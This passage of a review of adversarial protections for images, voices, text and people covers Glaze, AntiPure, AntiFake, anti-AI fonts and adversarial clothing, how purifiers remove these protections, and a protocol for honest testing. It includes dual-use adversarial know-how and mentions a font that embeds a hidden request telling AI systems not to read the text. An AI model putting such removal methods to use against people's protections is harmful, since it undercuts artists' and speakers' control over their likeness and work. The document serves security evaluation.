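The main tests used photos of 50 people from each of two collections, with a perturbation budget equivalent to 8/255. The opponent cleaned the photos with GrIDPure, a gentler version of DiffPure, and then ran DreamBooth. The table shows how closely the generated faces matched the real person and how distorted the pictures were, as measured by BRISQUE, which is higher for worse-looking pictures.

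| Protection | Similarity, CelebA-HQ | Similarity, VGGFace2 | Distortion, CelebA-HQ | Distortion, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31 | 37 |
| Mist | 0.67 | 0.59 | 37 | 44 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.64 | 0.59 | 32 | 38 |
| SimAC | 0.67 | 0.61 | 34 | 40 |
| AntiPure | 0.61 | 0.55 | 44 | 46 |

AntiPure did best in every column, but the faces still resembled the person. For unprotected, uncleaned CelebA-HQ photos, the similarity was 0.69 and the distortion score was 16. A detector also found a face in at least 90% of the pictures generated from AntiPure photos. Yang and colleagues accept that AntiPure may not hide a person's identity, but they argue that it leaves enough speckles and odd textures for people to recognise the generated pictures as fake. That may help against deception, but it does much less for someone whose likeness appears in a humiliating picture.

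More cleaning made AntiPure stronger. When GrIDPure was increased from 10 to 40 rounds, the similarity fell from 0.64 to 0.60 for AntiPure but rose from 0.60 to 0.64 for Anti-DreamBooth. An opponent facing AntiPure would therefore do better to clean lightly, and could learn this by comparing results.

Yang and colleagues also tested simpler changes to the CelebA-HQ photos. Saving them as JPEGs weakened the protection somewhat, rotating them made little difference, and cropping and enlarging them strengthened it. None of these methods was adapted to AntiPure. Its perturbation forms a regular grid in the fine detail, which a network trained on pairs of clean and altered photos could probably learn to recognise.

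Yang and colleagues also assume that the protector using AntiPure has full access to the purifier, and they leave transfer to unknown purifiers for later work. AntiPure still gave the lowest similarity when they switched the generator from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 1.5, but they kept the same purifier. A harder test would be a purifier of a different design, such as EditorClean, which Zhao and colleagues did not test against AntiPure.

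### The h-space

Another approach is to make the change in the features a generator uses to represent meaning. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses its input in stages, then expands it. Researchers call the features at the point of greatest compression the h-space. Moving along certain directions in this space changes a generated face in recognisable ways, so these features seem to describe the image's content more than its individual pixels.

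Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, introduced HAAD, which trains only this middle block of the generator. At each of 250 steps, HAAD updates the block to lower the noise-prediction error on the picture, and changes the picture to raise that error. A variant, HAAD-KV, trains only the weights that connect the words of a prompt to parts of the image, which reduces the number of trained weights from 97 million to about 5 million.

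With a budget of 4/255, HAAD-KV lowered the similarity of generated faces to the real person from 0.69 to 0.51, slightly better than HAAD's 0.52. The opponent used DreamBooth with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. A detector still found a face in 90% of the pictures. The tests covered ten people and ten painters.

Xu and colleagues tested the protection against added noise, blur, JPEG compression, resizing and an upscaler, and then against noisy upscaling and IMPRESS. None of these was adapted to HAAD. For the last two, they used the image model CLIP to measure how similar the generated pictures were to the real photos:

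| Photos used for fine-tuning | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 83.1 |
| HAAD-KV | 71.9 |
| HAAD-KV, then IMPRESS | 74.6 |
| HAAD-KV, then noisy upscaling | 77.6 |

They conclude that HAAD-KV remains effective. By this measure, though, noisy upscaling removed about half of the protection and IMPRESS removed about a quarter. Noisy upscaling also damages pictures, so some of the half that remained may be that damage rather than protection. The comparison cannot separate the two because it does not include unprotected photos that went through the same process.

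The tests with simpler processing have the same problem. They used a quality score on which a higher number means a worse picture and so, supposedly, better protection. For the older tool AdvDM, this score rose from 24.0 to 33.2 after upscaling. The upscaler is unlikely to have strengthened AdvDM's perturbation, so the score probably also reflects damage from the processing. HAAD-KV still scored higher than the other tools in most of these tests, but it is unclear how much of its protection survived.

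### Low frequencies

Compression and purification mainly alter an image's fine detail, or high frequencies. A change spread over broad areas, in the low frequencies, should therefore be harder to remove. StyleGuard partly follows this idea by shifting the average and spread of an image's features towards those of another style, so the change does not depend on particular spots that a crop could cut away.

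The watermark VINE is the clearest test of whether low-frequency signals survive removal. A watermark only has to remain readable by its own detector, so VINE can't show whether such a signal would also mislead a model, as a protective perturbation must.

In the off-the-shelf study, DiffPure left 99% of VINE's watermarks detectable, but a 0.7% crop erased nearly all of them because much of the signal was near the edges. Cropping also helped remove Tree-Ring, another low-frequency watermark. One version of UnMarker, a specialised removal method, left 96% of Tree-Ring watermarks detectable without cropping, but only 18% when it also cropped up to a tenth of the image.

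The off-the-shelf team still considers low frequencies promising, because the weakness came from where VINE put its signal. A protector could spread the signal over the whole picture, but people notice broad changes in tone and colour more easily than fine-grained ones. AntiPure works in the high frequencies partly for that reason. Its photos were closer to the originals than those of the four older tools in the table above, as measured by one version of the perceptual distance LPIPS.

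### The argument from human perception

All these designs face a more general objection. A protected picture is useful only if people can still see what it shows, and they see it from the same pixels that a model receives. If a machine can do what human vision does, then some possible model can recognize the content too.

The argument can be made precise. Let $h(x)$ stand for everything a person perceives in picture $x$. If the perturbation is truly invisible, then $h(x+\delta) = h(x)$. Now consider a model $M$ that uses only what a person would perceive, so that $M(x) = k(h(x))$ for some function $k$. It follows that

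$$M(x+\delta) = k(h(x+\delta)) = k(h(x)) = M(x)$$

This model responds to the protected picture exactly as it would to the original, whatever method the protector used. If the change is visible, $h(x+\delta)$ and $h(x)$ differ, but people still recognise the subject and the style, and a model could in principle do the same.

The weakest premise is that a machine can compute $h$. Human vision is a physical process, so there is no obvious reason why a machine could not model it, but nobody has built such a model. In one removal method, INSIGHT, the opponent photographs the protected picture and uses the photo as a rough substitute for what a person would see in it.

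If the premise is right, no perturbation can protect a picture from every possible model while leaving it useful to people. A certificate of unlearnability does not contradict this, because it covers only a stated set of models. But the argument does not establish what a suitable model would cost, how much data it would need, when someone might build it, or whether any model in use today can get past a particular protection. Hönig and colleagues note that even the proof that DiffPure tends to weaken perturbations holds only under idealised conditions.

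Current models are still far from $h$. Someone with full access to a model can usually find a tiny change that misleads it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a budget of 4/255 was enough to mislead an ordinary ResNet-50 on every picture. Four classifiers trained to resist such changes still erred on 14% to 42% of pictures.

This helps the protector little, because those figures come from perturbations computed on the same model they were meant to mislead. The protector has to release the picture before the opponent chooses a model. When Wang and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 perturbations on three other ordinary classifiers, the perturbations succeeded 2.8% of the time on average. The best of six methods designed to transfer between models reached 14.3%.

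A protector can improve on this with a larger perturbation budget and a surrogate trained to resist perturbations. With a budget of 16/255 and such a surrogate, the same plain method misled four ordinary classifiers 68% to 96% of the time, although Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large can cause errors just by degrading the picture. The opponent can also switch to a resistant model. At 4/255, perturbations computed on one resistant classifier misled another only about 6% of the time.

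## Does the idea do better with voices, text and live cameras?

Protections for pictures may fail because of something specific to pictures, or because the protector has to act first. The protector also has to act first with voice recordings, and the protection can be removed from them too. Text leaves almost no room for invisible changes, so recent tools hide the text by other means. With a live camera, the protector can adapt to a model already in use, but loses that advantage if someone keeps the footage.

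### AntiFake

A voice-cloning program needs only a few seconds of someone's speech. Its encoder turns the speech into a speaker embedding, which describes the voice, and a generative model then speaks any text in that voice. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, alter a recording before its owner posts it, so that the embedding no longer describes the owner:

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\left(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\right) - \alpha\, M(\delta)$$

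Here $x$ is the recording, $g$ the encoder and $D$ the distance between two embeddings. $M$ measures how noticeable the perturbation $\delta$ is to a listener, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty.

Shifting the embedding as far as possible makes the cloning program produce silence or whistling, which alerts the opponent. One version of AntiFake therefore aims for a fixed distance, and another moves the embedding towards that of a real decoy speaker. To help choose the decoy, the user listens to five strangers and rates how different each one sounds from their own voice.

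Cloning programs often split a recording into segments and combine their embeddings, so large shifts in some segments' embeddings can hide very small shifts in others. AntiFake therefore gives more weight to the segments whose embeddings have shifted least. It also accounts for how well people hear each frequency and how loud the speech is, because loud speech masks noise.

The protector does not know the opponent's encoder, so AntiFake computes the perturbation on four encoders at once. Yu and colleagues tested it on 600 cloned clips that sounded like the victim and had passed a speaker-verification system, which checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person. When they cloned the same voices from protected recordings, at least 98.5% of the clips failed the check. With ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose encoder they did not know, 97.7% failed. Perturbations computed on a single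 encoder stopped at most 17% of the ElevenLabs clones.

ElevenLabs was the only real test of transfer, because the four open-source programs used encoders from AntiFake's own set. When the team left out the encoder matching one of these programs, Tortoise, protection against Tortoise fell from 99.2% to 24.6%. Leaving out the encoder for another, AdaptVC, reduced protection against AdaptVC only from 99.4% to 74.8%. AntiFake's protection may therefore vary widely against unfamiliar encoders.

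The protected speech remained usable. The 24 participants in a user study transcribed it correctly and rated its quality 3.54 out of 5 on average.

The team also tried to defeat its own tool. Filtering out some frequencies weakened the protection most, but degraded the speech so much that no clone passed verification. In another test, an opponent repeatedly adjusted each recording, using the verification system's score and feedback from human listeners. Only 3 of 100 clones passed, each after roughly 8,000 to 9,000 attempts. Yu and colleagues warned that future purification methods might need no knowledge of the speaker or the original recording, and such a method appeared within two years.

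### De-AntiFake

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested AntiFake and two other tools against opponents who clean recordings before cloning the voices in them. AudioPure, an existing diffusion purifier for sound, removed much of the perturbation but left the speech muffled and made different speakers' embeddings more alike. These side effects matter little for recognising spoken commands, but cloning depends on the vocal details that were lost.

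The team therefore added a second stage, which uses a transcript to restore detail. It works out from the transcript which speech sound occurs at each moment and looks up the average sound pattern for it. The transcript remains reliable because the perturbation targets the speaker's identity and hardly affects the words. Protected and ordinary speech are similar after the first stage, so the team could train the second stage without protected recordings, using ordinary recordings and their purified versions.

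They cloned 25 speakers from unprotected speech with six programs and kept the 739 clips that at least one of two verification systems accepted. The table shows the percentage of clones that each system accepted when the opponent started from protected speech.

| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15 and 16 | 40 and 45 | 66 and 76 |
| AttackVC | 11 and 11 | 73 and 78 | 75 and 86 |
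| VoiceGuard | 4 and 4 | 66 and 71 | 72 and 83 |

AntiFake resisted the older purifier better than the other tools did, but the new method removed most of that advantage. Simple signal processing still failed against AntiFake, as its makers had found. Twenty listeners in a test also found that clones made from cleaned speech sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected speech.

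AntiFake has another weakness that the first column doesn't show. It let through at most 6% of clones from the four programs it was designed to counter, but 33% to 46% from two others, OpenVoice and SeedVC. An opponent could have got past it fairly often just by using one of those two.

Fan and colleagues also tested a protector who knows the cleaning method and adapts to it. One verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. However, they ran this test on AttackVC, not AntiFake, and calculated gradients either as if cleaning changed nothing or through its first stage only. Wang and colleagues found that the first of these shortcuts works poorly for images, so a stronger protection may be possible.

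### Why text needs a different method

A pixel value can rise from 200 to 203 without anyone noticing, but changing "a" to "b" produces a different letter, even though computers store them as the adjacent numbers 97 and 98. A gradient can still help identify which replacement would mislead a model most, but the protector has to swap a whole letter or word, and the reader sees a misspelling or a different sentence. AttriGuard could change four of a user's 23 app ratings because nobody had to read them as prose, whereas few writers would accept four wrong words in 23.

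Several recent fonts exploit the gap between the text stored in a page and the shapes that appear on the screen. With most of them, the scraper receives the wrong characters, so even a model that processes those characters correctly gets the wrong text. This is obfuscation, not an adversarial example in the strict sense, which would be a small change computed to make a model misread its input.

The Royal Melbourne Institute of Technology (RMIT), an advertising agency and the Australian Writers' Guild launched one such tool, Sans AI (Bledsoe, 2026, *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI*). MacWright (2026) examined its output in *Sans AI* and found that the version for social media uses no custom font. It stores each word backwards, adds an instruction to display it from right to left, and replaces some letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. The version for websites replaces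 letters with codes that have no standard meaning and supplies a font that draws the right shape for each code. It also includes a hidden request that AI systems not read the text.

The page has to include the font so that people can read it, which also gives an opponent the key to decoding the text. The opponent doesn't need to study the font, because a program can display the page and read the result as an image. The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026) tested this on a one-page PDF. The AI model Claude got nothing from the extracted text, but it read all nine paragraphs word for word in seconds from an image of the page. The test covered only one document and one model, but the font's makers had already warned that screenshots get round the tool, as Gach reports in *New 'Machine Resistant' Font Can't Be Read By AI* (2026). They designed it to resist passive scraping on a mass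 scale.

The test also showed that people who depend on screen readers do lose access, because they cannot look at the screen instead. The blogger is blind, and the screen reader, which speaks the stored text aloud, had nothing to read.

ShieldFont gives scrapers readable but false text. Some of the words in the page's code are decoys, and the font draws the real words in their place. It does this with a standard font feature that normally joins pairs of letters neatly, as Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* explains. In ShieldFont's *Live demo*, a scraper collects a sentence about "why I beefed microwaving that, and what I crashed to do exclusively." The aim resembles poisoning, since the decoys could mislead a model trained on the page's code, but an opponent who reads the screen instead gets the real words.

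ShieldFont's makers tried to make the text accessible to blind readers by hiding the decoys from screen readers and offering a button that unlocks the original. But when the Inclusive Lens blogger opened the demo, the screen reader read the decoys aloud and the blogger could not find the button.

Two other designs target models that read images. Mixfont's *Decoy Font* (2026) draws each letter as a thin, sharp outline over a different, blurry letter. Up close, the outlines spell a decoy message. From a distance, the blurry letters spell the real one. This comes closer to an adversarial example because it tries to make a model misread an image, but anyone can see the alteration. Dugnutt (2026), in *Decoy is an ambigious font that "hides" from AI*, reports that casual tests suggest it does not work very well. Shrinking an image has much the same effect as stepping back from it, so this is unsurprising.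 Mixfont's Ghost Font uses video in which the dots that form the words move one way and the background dots move the other. A single frame shows only noise, but a program that compares frames could in principle recover the movement. People also find the effect tiring to read.

### Faces and clothing

Face paint and patterned clothes work by evasion, so the protector moves after the camera's operator has chosen a model.

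An early approach, CV dazzle, used make-up and asymmetric hair to break up the patterns that software uses to find faces. The artist Adam Harvey is its best-known designer. The technique had some success against common software, but it attracts attention from people, and advances in face recognition have made it less effective.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, computed a pattern from a recogniser's gradients instead. They restricted the changes to glasses frames, chose printable colours, and optimised the pattern over several photos so that it would still work despite small movements. In indoor tests with three wearers, the recognisers misidentified them in 80% to 100% of images. The team had full access to the recognisers, which someone walking past a security camera does not have.

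Clothing has the added difficulty that it creases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-Shirt!*, included the way cloth bends in their calculation. The shirt hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 74% of frames in simulation and 57% in real video. That is a high rate for a printed shirt but a low one for avoiding surveillance, because the camera gets many chances. If each frame were independent, the wearer would escape detection in ten frames in a row only about 0.4% of the time:

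$$0.57^{10} \approx 0.004$$

Neighbouring frames are similar, so the chance of staying hidden throughout a video is probably higher than it would be if frames were independent, but a success rate for single frames still overstates it.

The designer Simon Weckert sells a shirt with a pattern developed by trial and error. According to Caffier (2026) in *Trend Alert*, Weckert showed a pattern to a detector, measured how confidently it still found a person, adjusted the pattern and repeated the process. He tested the shirt on a version of YOLO. Caffier then tried a similar browser-based detector, which found the people in the background but missed the man wearing the shirt in the foreground. Neither account gives a success rate, and a detector that looks for faces instead of whole bodies might still find the wearer.

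If the operator keeps the footage, a later model can be run on it. The closest measurement is a test by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on still photographs, in which a classifier five years newer recognised most of the altered pictures. A printed pattern might stay effective longer because it can be much larger and bolder than an invisible perturbation. But a person watching the footage can still see whoever is wearing it.

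### Website fingerprinting

Someone who can observe an encrypted connection, such as an internet provider, can see the size, timing and direction of the data packets but not their contents. These patterns differ between websites, and a classifier trained on them can often guess which site a person is visiting, even through the anonymity network Tor. The protector can add dummy packets or delay real ones but cannot drop any real ones, so the size of the perturbation is measured in extra traffic and waiting time.

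Protecting a live connection doesn't stop an opponent from adapting, because anyone can install the protection, visit websites with it and train a classifier on the altered traffic. Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) found in *Mockingbird* that ordinary adversarial examples fail against an opponent who does this. Their own method changes the traffic in random directions instead of following a predictable gradient. It reduced such an opponent's accuracy from 98% to between 42% and 58%, still far better than guessing among many sites, and increased traffic by 58%.

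Calculating a perturbation for a whole visit also requires knowing the traffic in advance. In *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) solve this by preparing bursts of dummy packets that work whatever the user loads. The bursts depend on a secret that the user holds, so an opponent who trains on traffic made with other secrets learns the wrong bursts. The researchers report more than 94% protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had called a similar secret for face cloaks an open problem. Changing the secret can protect future visits, but an opponent who recorded earlier visits can still try better classifiers on them.

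### When an update comes in time

A protector can change a shirt, a web page or a pattern of dummy packets at any time, but the change affects only what the opponent collects afterwards. How much that helps depends on when the opponent needs an answer. A camera system that opens a door has to produce a result while the person is standing there, so a better model released two years later can't change that result. An investigator searching stored footage can wait for the better model, which might defeat the same shirt.

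The protector also needs to know when to update. A Tor developer can test a defence against published classifiers, and a writer can run a scraper on their own page. Someone walking past a camera usually doesn't know which model it uses or whether it has detected them. They may be able to change the pattern before their next walk, but without a result they can't tell whether or how to change it.

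## How can a protection be tested honestly?

People who post protected pictures rarely learn whether the protection worked, so they rely on published tests, usually run by the tool's makers. In several of these tests, the reported success rate was above 90%, but it fell sharply when other researchers changed the training script, used a newer purifier or tried harder to remove the perturbation.

### The burden of proof

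No number of failed removal attempts can prove that a protection works, because the claim covers every method an opponent might use, and a single success refutes it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out the same asymmetry for classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples. The designers of these classifiers want adversarial examples to fail, whereas protectors want them to work, but both commit to a design that an opponent can study before responding.

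Failed removals still provide some evidence. Suppose a removal method fails on all 100 pictures in a test. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of that result is

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3%. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that this method, with these settings, works on fewer than about 3% of similar pictures. The result does not limit how often an untested method might work.

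### How defences of classifiers failed

Three studies between 2017 and 2020 re-examined 32 defences of classifiers and got past 30 of them at least partly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten detectors, which try to recognise adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against a standard attack that ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner also designed attacks for each detector and got past all ten.

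Stopping after one failed attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. One detector runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen parts switched off, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. In Carlini and Wagner's first attack, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that the values of their own objective varied too widely for the gradient method to work well. With a better objective, 98% of the images got through. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

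Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient hard to use but did not remove the underlying weakness, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded each image at random. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy in the hardest test its designers ran. The designers did not test it over many more random choices because they considered this computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random choices, a method some protectors now use.

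They also list signs of a faulty test. For example, an attacker who knows the model should do at least as well as one who does not, and allowing larger changes should raise the attack's success rate. If the results show the opposite, the attack probably needs more work.

In 2017, almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences for their variety and still got past every one. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the designers' attacks, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Running a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor substitute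 for studying the particular defence.

One reason to have outsiders test a tool is that its designers may lack experience with how defences fail. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of all three studies, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that one defence from a leading security conference took only an hour or two to break, and that it failed in a way he recognised from earlier work.

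### Glaze without any removal

The tests of Glaze show how much a result can depend on how it is measured. In the original study by Shan and colleagues, artists rated the protection successful about 4% of the time even when the generator had learned from unprotected pictures, because the imitations were poor. With Glaze, they rated it successful about 94% of the time, so the imitation might have succeeded in the remaining 6% or so.

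Hönig and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two imitations, one made by a model trained on protected pictures and the other by a model trained on unprotected pictures. If judges choose the imitation from protected pictures 50% of the time, no protection is left.

To compare the two studies, they worked out the highest rate that the original ratings would allow. A judge should prefer the image learned from protected art only if that imitation succeeded ($S_p$) or the one learned from unprotected art failed ($F_u$). Otherwise the judge is comparing a bad imitation with a good one. The probability that at least one of these events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities:

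$$P(\text{protected preferred}) \le P(S_p) + P(F_u) \approx 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10$$

The unrounded ratings give 10.3% for the working artists and 10.9% for the historical ones.

Hönig and colleagues then fine-tuned a generator on Glaze-protected pictures with an ordinary script, without trying to remove the perturbation. They report that judges preferred the resulting images about 30% of the time. The table gives the averages for the three tools they tested, again without removal.

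| Tool | Preferred for style, % | Preferred for quality, % |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 30.8 | 22.2 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Mist | 19.4 | 9.0 |

Both Glaze figures are well above 10%. Careless judges would push the results towards 50%, but the same judges preferred the Mist images for quality only 9% of the time, so most were probably paying attention.

The 10% limit is less secure than it looks, because it assumes that imitations from unprotected art fail only 4% of the time. In a separate check by Hönig and colleagues, crowd workers rated just over 70% of such imitations successful. If 30% failed, the limit would rise to 36%, and the result for Glaze would no longer contradict the original ratings. But that limit assumes that judges always prefer the protected image when both imitations fail. If they split evenly whenever both fail or both succeed, and the failures are independent,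 the expected rate is

$$0.06 \times 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.06 \times 0.70 + 0.94 \times 0.30\right) = 0.18$$

The result for style is far above 18%, but the result for quality is not. Glaze therefore probably protected less well than it did in its makers' test, but the difference is probably smaller than comparing 30% with 10% suggests.

Hönig and colleagues think the training script explains most of the difference. They found that the script the Glaze team gave them used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper reports version 2.1. In their example images for one artist, Stas Voloshin, Glaze disrupted the imitation much more with the team's script than with the ordinary one. The team's script also produced worse imitations from unprotected pictures, and a weak imitation process can make a protection look stronger than it is. However, one artist is too few to measure the effect,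 and the studies also used different judges and versions of Glaze.

The results varied widely between artists. On style, the rate with Glaze and no removal ranged from 8% for one contemporary artist to 56% for another. With only 50 votes per artist, 56% is indistinguishable from 50%, so the second artist had no measurable protection of style even though nobody had tried to remove Glaze. Someone deciding whether to post a picture needs to know how often the tool fails this badly, and the average of 30.8% does not show that.

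### Old purifiers and missing steps

A test can also use an outdated removal method. Mist's developers tested it against DiffPure with an old, low-resolution diffusion model, but Hönig and colleagues found that a newer model removed the perturbation much better. Similarly, the Glaze team tested upscaling but not noisy upscaling, which is more effective.

The Glaze study also tested whether an opponent could detect protected pictures and discard them. A general-purpose detector of unusual images, trained on 20 originals by each artist, found fewer than 53% of the protected pictures. Two years later, LightShed detected almost every picture altered with Nightshade, a closely related tool. The Glaze result showed the limits of one detector but could not show that protected pictures were hard to detect.

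Some tests left out removal altogether. In their test of portrait protections, Chen and colleagues add a cleaning function $\mathcal{P}$ to the standard description of an opponent who fine-tunes a generator with DreamBooth:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_{\text{DB}}\left(\mathcal{P}(x_i+\delta_i),\, \theta\right)$$

The protector then has to choose perturbations $\delta_i$ that still work after cleaning. Chen and colleagues assume that the protector knows the opponent's generator and training prompt. This assumption is fair for testing a removal method, because a method that defeats a well-informed protector will probably defeat a less informed one. It would give the protector too much of an advantage in a test meant to show that a protection works.

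### The dispute over IMPRESS

IMPRESS, a method for removing protective perturbations, led to a dispute about how to test such removal. It alters a picture until a generator's encoder and decoder can reproduce it closely. Cao and colleagues reported that it restored most of a generator's ability to imitate Glaze-protected art. They measured this partly with a test from the Glaze paper, which checks whether the image model CLIP ranks the artist's genre among its top three.

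Shan and colleagues replied that Cao and colleagues had focused on famous artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the generator already knew. When Shan and colleagues ran IMPRESS on works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. So did imitations of two historical painters with smoother styles, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. IMPRESS also blurred the texture of unprotected pictures.

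The team's last objection was that the CLIP measure can count a bad imitation as a success, because CLIP still classifies a very poor Cubist picture as Cubist. Results from the original Glaze study support this. With the generator DALL·E-mega and no protection, artists rated the imitation of working artists a failure about 32% of the time, while CLIP assigned the wrong genre only 6% of the time. A genre is also much broader than one person's style. The Glaze team said it had stopped using the measure in October 2023.

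These objections were reasonable, but the only evidence for the other three was example pictures from a few artists. The team gave no ratings or success rates, so readers cannot tell how typical the examples were.

Hönig and colleagues answered some of the objections the following year. They used human judges and included five contemporary artists, after checking that the generator could not imitate these artists when given only their names. Noisy upscaling, their most successful method, worked about equally well for contemporary and historical artists. They also tested whether the upscaling damaged unprotected pictures by six of the artists. Judges preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% of the time for style, so they saw little damage.

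That answer applies to noisy upscaling, but the results for IMPRESS++, a modified version of IMPRESS, are less favourable. The preference rates below, in percent, are averages of the published figures for the artists in each group.

| Training pictures | Contemporary, quality | Contemporary, style | Historical, quality | Historical, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze, no removal | 14 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
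| Glaze, then IMPRESS++ | 27 | 20 | 44 | 36 |

IMPRESS++ improved the quality of the imitations in both groups. It hardly changed how well they matched the historical artists' styles, and it made the match worse for contemporary artists. The rates were higher for historical artists even before removal. With five artists in each group, these differences are uncertain, but they support the Glaze team's view that results for famous artists overstate how well IMPRESS works. They do not show that Glaze is secure, because a simpler method did better.

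Cao and colleagues had also tried to build a version of Glaze that resists IMPRESS. They added a third term to Glaze's objective, so that the protected picture would survive the encoder $E$ and decoder $D$:

$$\beta\, \lVert (x+\delta) - D(E(x+\delta)) \rVert_2^2$$

The test used five values of the weight $\beta$. When the pictures were cleaned with IMPRESS, CLIP recognised the genre in 82% to 86% of imitations at every weight. At the largest weight, CLIP recognised it in 77% of imitations even without cleaning, so most of the protection was already gone. The new term may conflict with the original objective, which is to make the encoder misrepresent the picture.

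The researchers who developed the removal method now bear the burden of proof. Attempts to resist IMPRESS with five weights and one alternative optimiser failed, but that does not show that every protection would fail. The same applies to the two failed attempts in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* to build protections that survive the paper's own cleaner.

### Who should judge an imitation?

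Shan and colleagues argued in the original Glaze study that direct feedback from professional artists was the only reliable measure of success. Several artists in the study said they could see differences between imitations and originals on close inspection but doubted that the public would notice.

Artists are probably the best judges of style, but buyers decide what to commission, so a tool could succeed by one standard and fail by the other.

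Artists are hard to recruit for such tests. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to expose weaknesses in the tools, and too few took part to produce useful statistics. The Glaze team recruited artists through professional networks that had helped with the project. Those artists may have wanted the tool to work, although they clearly distinguished between imitations from protected and unprotected art. In their reply to Cao and colleagues, Shan and colleagues added that professionals can be too expensive to recruit and that ordinary online raters often lack the expertise.

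Online raters also need supervision. In a first trial by Hönig and colleagues, the answers were barely better than random. The researchers then trained the raters, asked them about noise and detail before the main questions, and mixed in comparisons with obvious answers. They kept answers only from people who got at least 80% of those comparisons right. Such checks remove careless raters but cannot make the others as skilled as painters at judging images.

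Hönig and colleagues also argue that choosing between two imitations is easier than rating one on its own. The comparison allows for styles that the generator imitates badly even from unprotected art. But it does not show whether either image is good enough to sell, so a thorough test needs both comparisons and individual ratings.

### Why repeated tries matter

An opponent can try several removal methods, generate many images and keep the best one. If each of four independent tries succeeds 40% of the time, the probability that at least one succeeds is

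$$1 - (1-0.4)^4 = 1 - 0.1296 \approx 0.87$$

Carlini makes the same point about classifiers that are still right 70% of the time under attack. He says that to an attacker, this means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works." If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one works is 76%.

Real tries are not independent, because if one method fails on a style, the others may fail on it too. In the extreme case, every try succeeds for the same 40% of artists and fails for the rest, so four tries still succeed for only 40%. Hönig and colleagues found some of this dependence. For one contemporary artist protected with Glaze, the best of four methods for each prompt won only 24% of votes on quality and 34% on style.

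For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring the best attack on each image instead of the best attack on average. For protections, let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if the protection of picture $i$ survives removal method $a$, and 0 if it does not. The share of the $n$ pictures that survive every method is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_a\ s_{i,a}$$

If two methods each defeat the protection on a different half of the pictures, each method alone leaves 50% of them protected. An opponent who can use both gets past the protection on every picture.

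This score assumes that the opponent can tell when an attack has succeeded. Someone imitating an illustrator can look at the results, but a company cleaning millions of pictures cannot inspect each one. Hönig and colleagues also seem to have used the same votes to pick the best image and to score it, which would raise that image's score by chance even if all the images were equally good. Testers can avoid this by having one group of judges choose the image and another score it.

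### A protocol for testing protections

Much of the following comes from the recommendations in the three studies of classifiers, and the rest from faults in later tests of protections.

1. State the claim before the test, including the tool's version and settings, the perturbation budget, the use it should prevent, and what the opponent knows. "Protects art from AI" is too vague to test. "Stops at least 90% of attempts to imitate an artist by fine-tuning this generator, even after cleaning" is specific enough to fail.

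2. Show that the opponent's process works on unprotected pictures. Use several training scripts, including popular ones that the tool's makers did not write.

3. Ask outsiders to design removal methods for this particular tool. They should be able to run it on their own pictures, as a real opponent can, and should have no artificial limit on the number of attempts. They should also try current general-purpose image editors, as *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* recommends.

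4. Give outsiders enough access to test a closed-source tool properly. The Glaze team declined to share code with Hönig and colleagues, who had to use the public Windows program. It offered only three strengths, so they could not match its budget to those of the other tools. Makers who keep their code private can still give testers fixed versions and a way to set the budget, and keep old versions available for later tests.

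5. Test collections that are only partly protected, and let the opponent discard the protected pictures. The Glaze study tested collections in which a quarter of the pictures carried the perturbation, but its survey suggests that for nearly 60% of artists with work already online, no more than a fifth of their pictures would be protected after a year of using Glaze on everything new. A test with a quarter protected is therefore optimistic for most of these artists at first.

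6. Test generators and purifiers that the makers did not use during development, including newer ones. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but testers can compute perturbations using only models from several years ago and try them on today's. Every success rate should carry a date, and testers should repeat the test when a much better model appears.

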